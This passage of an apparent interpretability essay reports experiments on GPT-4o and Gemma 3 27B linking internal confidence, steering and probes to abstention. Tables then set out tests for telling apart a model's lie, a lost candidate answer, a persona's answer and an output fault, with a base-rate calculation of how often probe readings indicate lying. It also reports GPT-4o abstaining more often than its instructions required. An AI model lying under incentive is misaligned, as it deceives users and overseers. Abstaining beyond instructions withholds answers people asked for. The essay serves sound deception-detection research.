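The researchers first asked the model 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. They took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, after using separate questions to correct for overconfidence. They also asked the model to rate its confidence in words.

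The second phase repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Since the confidence scores came from prompts without an abstention option, they could not simply reflect a decision to abstain.

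In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activation in 25 low-confidence cases from the average in 25 high-confidence cases, using only correct answers. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model answered 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and fell to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as the model answered more questions it was likely to get wrong.

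A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the rule that connects confidence to abstention. These shares are less informative than they look because the measure of confidence also determines whether the model abstains. The analysis measured confidence by the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining, and the model picks the most probable option. The researchers used the same gap to choose the cases for the steering direction, so that direction might partly represent choosing the fifth option.

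In the fourth phase, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. It abstained more often at higher thresholds, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it would answer. It also abstained more often than its instructions required. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

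Linear probes on Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 58% of the variation in its corrected confidence and 39% of the variation in its verbal ratings. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, explained almost none of either. Probes trained to predict whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the corrected confidence score. The model seems to have relied on an internal estimate of its confidence, and the probes showed no sign of a more accurate hidden record of the right answer.

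This result comes closer to showing belief than most probe results, because a state measured in one setting predicts a different decision in another, and steering changes that decision. But confidence doesn't identify what the model believes, since a model may also be confident in a wrong answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### Canberra and Sydney again

The table shows what each explanation of the answer "Sydney" would lead an investigator to expect.

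| Test | Lie | Lost candidate | Persona's answer | Output fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score all the cities | Canberra clearly ahead throughout | Canberra ahead narrowly or briefly | May follow the character | Canberra ahead to the end |
| Rephrase the question | Still "Sydney" | Answer may change | Still "Sydney" | Answer varies even without rephrasing |
| Remove the role | Still "Sydney" if the motive remains | Little systematic change | "Canberra" | Little systematic change |
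| Reverse the incentive | Answer follows the incentive | Little systematic change | Little systematic change | Little systematic change |
| Ask where parliament meets, with nothing to gain from misleading | "Canberra" | Mixed | "Sydney" in the role | Usually "Canberra" |
| Make the model represent Sydney as the capital | Names another city | Still "Sydney" | Probably still "Sydney" | "Sydney" more often |
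| Check the output probabilities just before the answer | Sydney well ahead | Sydney ahead, perhaps narrowly | Sydney well ahead | Canberra ahead |

An output fault is the easiest explanation to identify, since the model should give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A lie and a persona's answer are harder to tell apart when the role gives the model a reason to lie. If the system prompt casts the model as a Sydney tourism official, removing the role also removes the reason to mislead, so the investigator would have to keep the role and change only what the official stands to gain.

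The sixth test is the hardest because it requires an intervention that changes what the model takes to be true without directly making it more likely to say "Sydney". Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do this, and directions used to detect truth often overlap with directions for the answer.

### How much one decoded answer proves

Suppose a model has given 10,000 wrong answers, 1% of which are lies. The table uses invented rates for how often a probe finds the correct answer when the model is lying and when it isn't. It then adds an incentive test. A case passes this test if the model gives the correct answer once it has nothing to gain from the wrong one.

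| Explanation | Wrong answers | Probe finds the correct answer | Also pass the incentive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 100 | 90 (90%) | 81 (90%) |
| Lost candidate | 3,000 | 2,400 (80%) | 240 (10%) |
| Persona's answer | 500 | 400 (80%) | 40 (10%) |
| Output fault | 400 | 360 (90%) | 216 (60%) |
| Correct answer never active | 6,000 | 300 (5%) | 6 (2%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,550 | 583 |

When the probe finds the correct answer, the probability that a wrong answer is a lie rises from 1% to 2.5% (90 of 3,550). A lost candidate is still almost 27 times as likely as a lie. Among the cases that also pass the incentive test, 13.9% (81 of 583) are lies.

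When a wrong answer is not a lie, the probe still finds the correct answer in 35% of cases. That figure is realistic and falls within the range that Ruscio and Thompson found for failures on ordinary questions. The 1% rate of lying is more arbitrary. If one wrong answer in five were a lie, the same probe reading would raise the probability of a lie to 39%.

More tests would help only if they supplied new information. A second probe at the next layer would probably find "Canberra" in nearly the same cases, including the mistaken ones, so it would add very little. If 1% of the cases are lies, a probe reading alone could make a lie at least 50% likely only if the probe found the correct answer in at most 90 of the 9,900 cases without a lie, or 0.9%.
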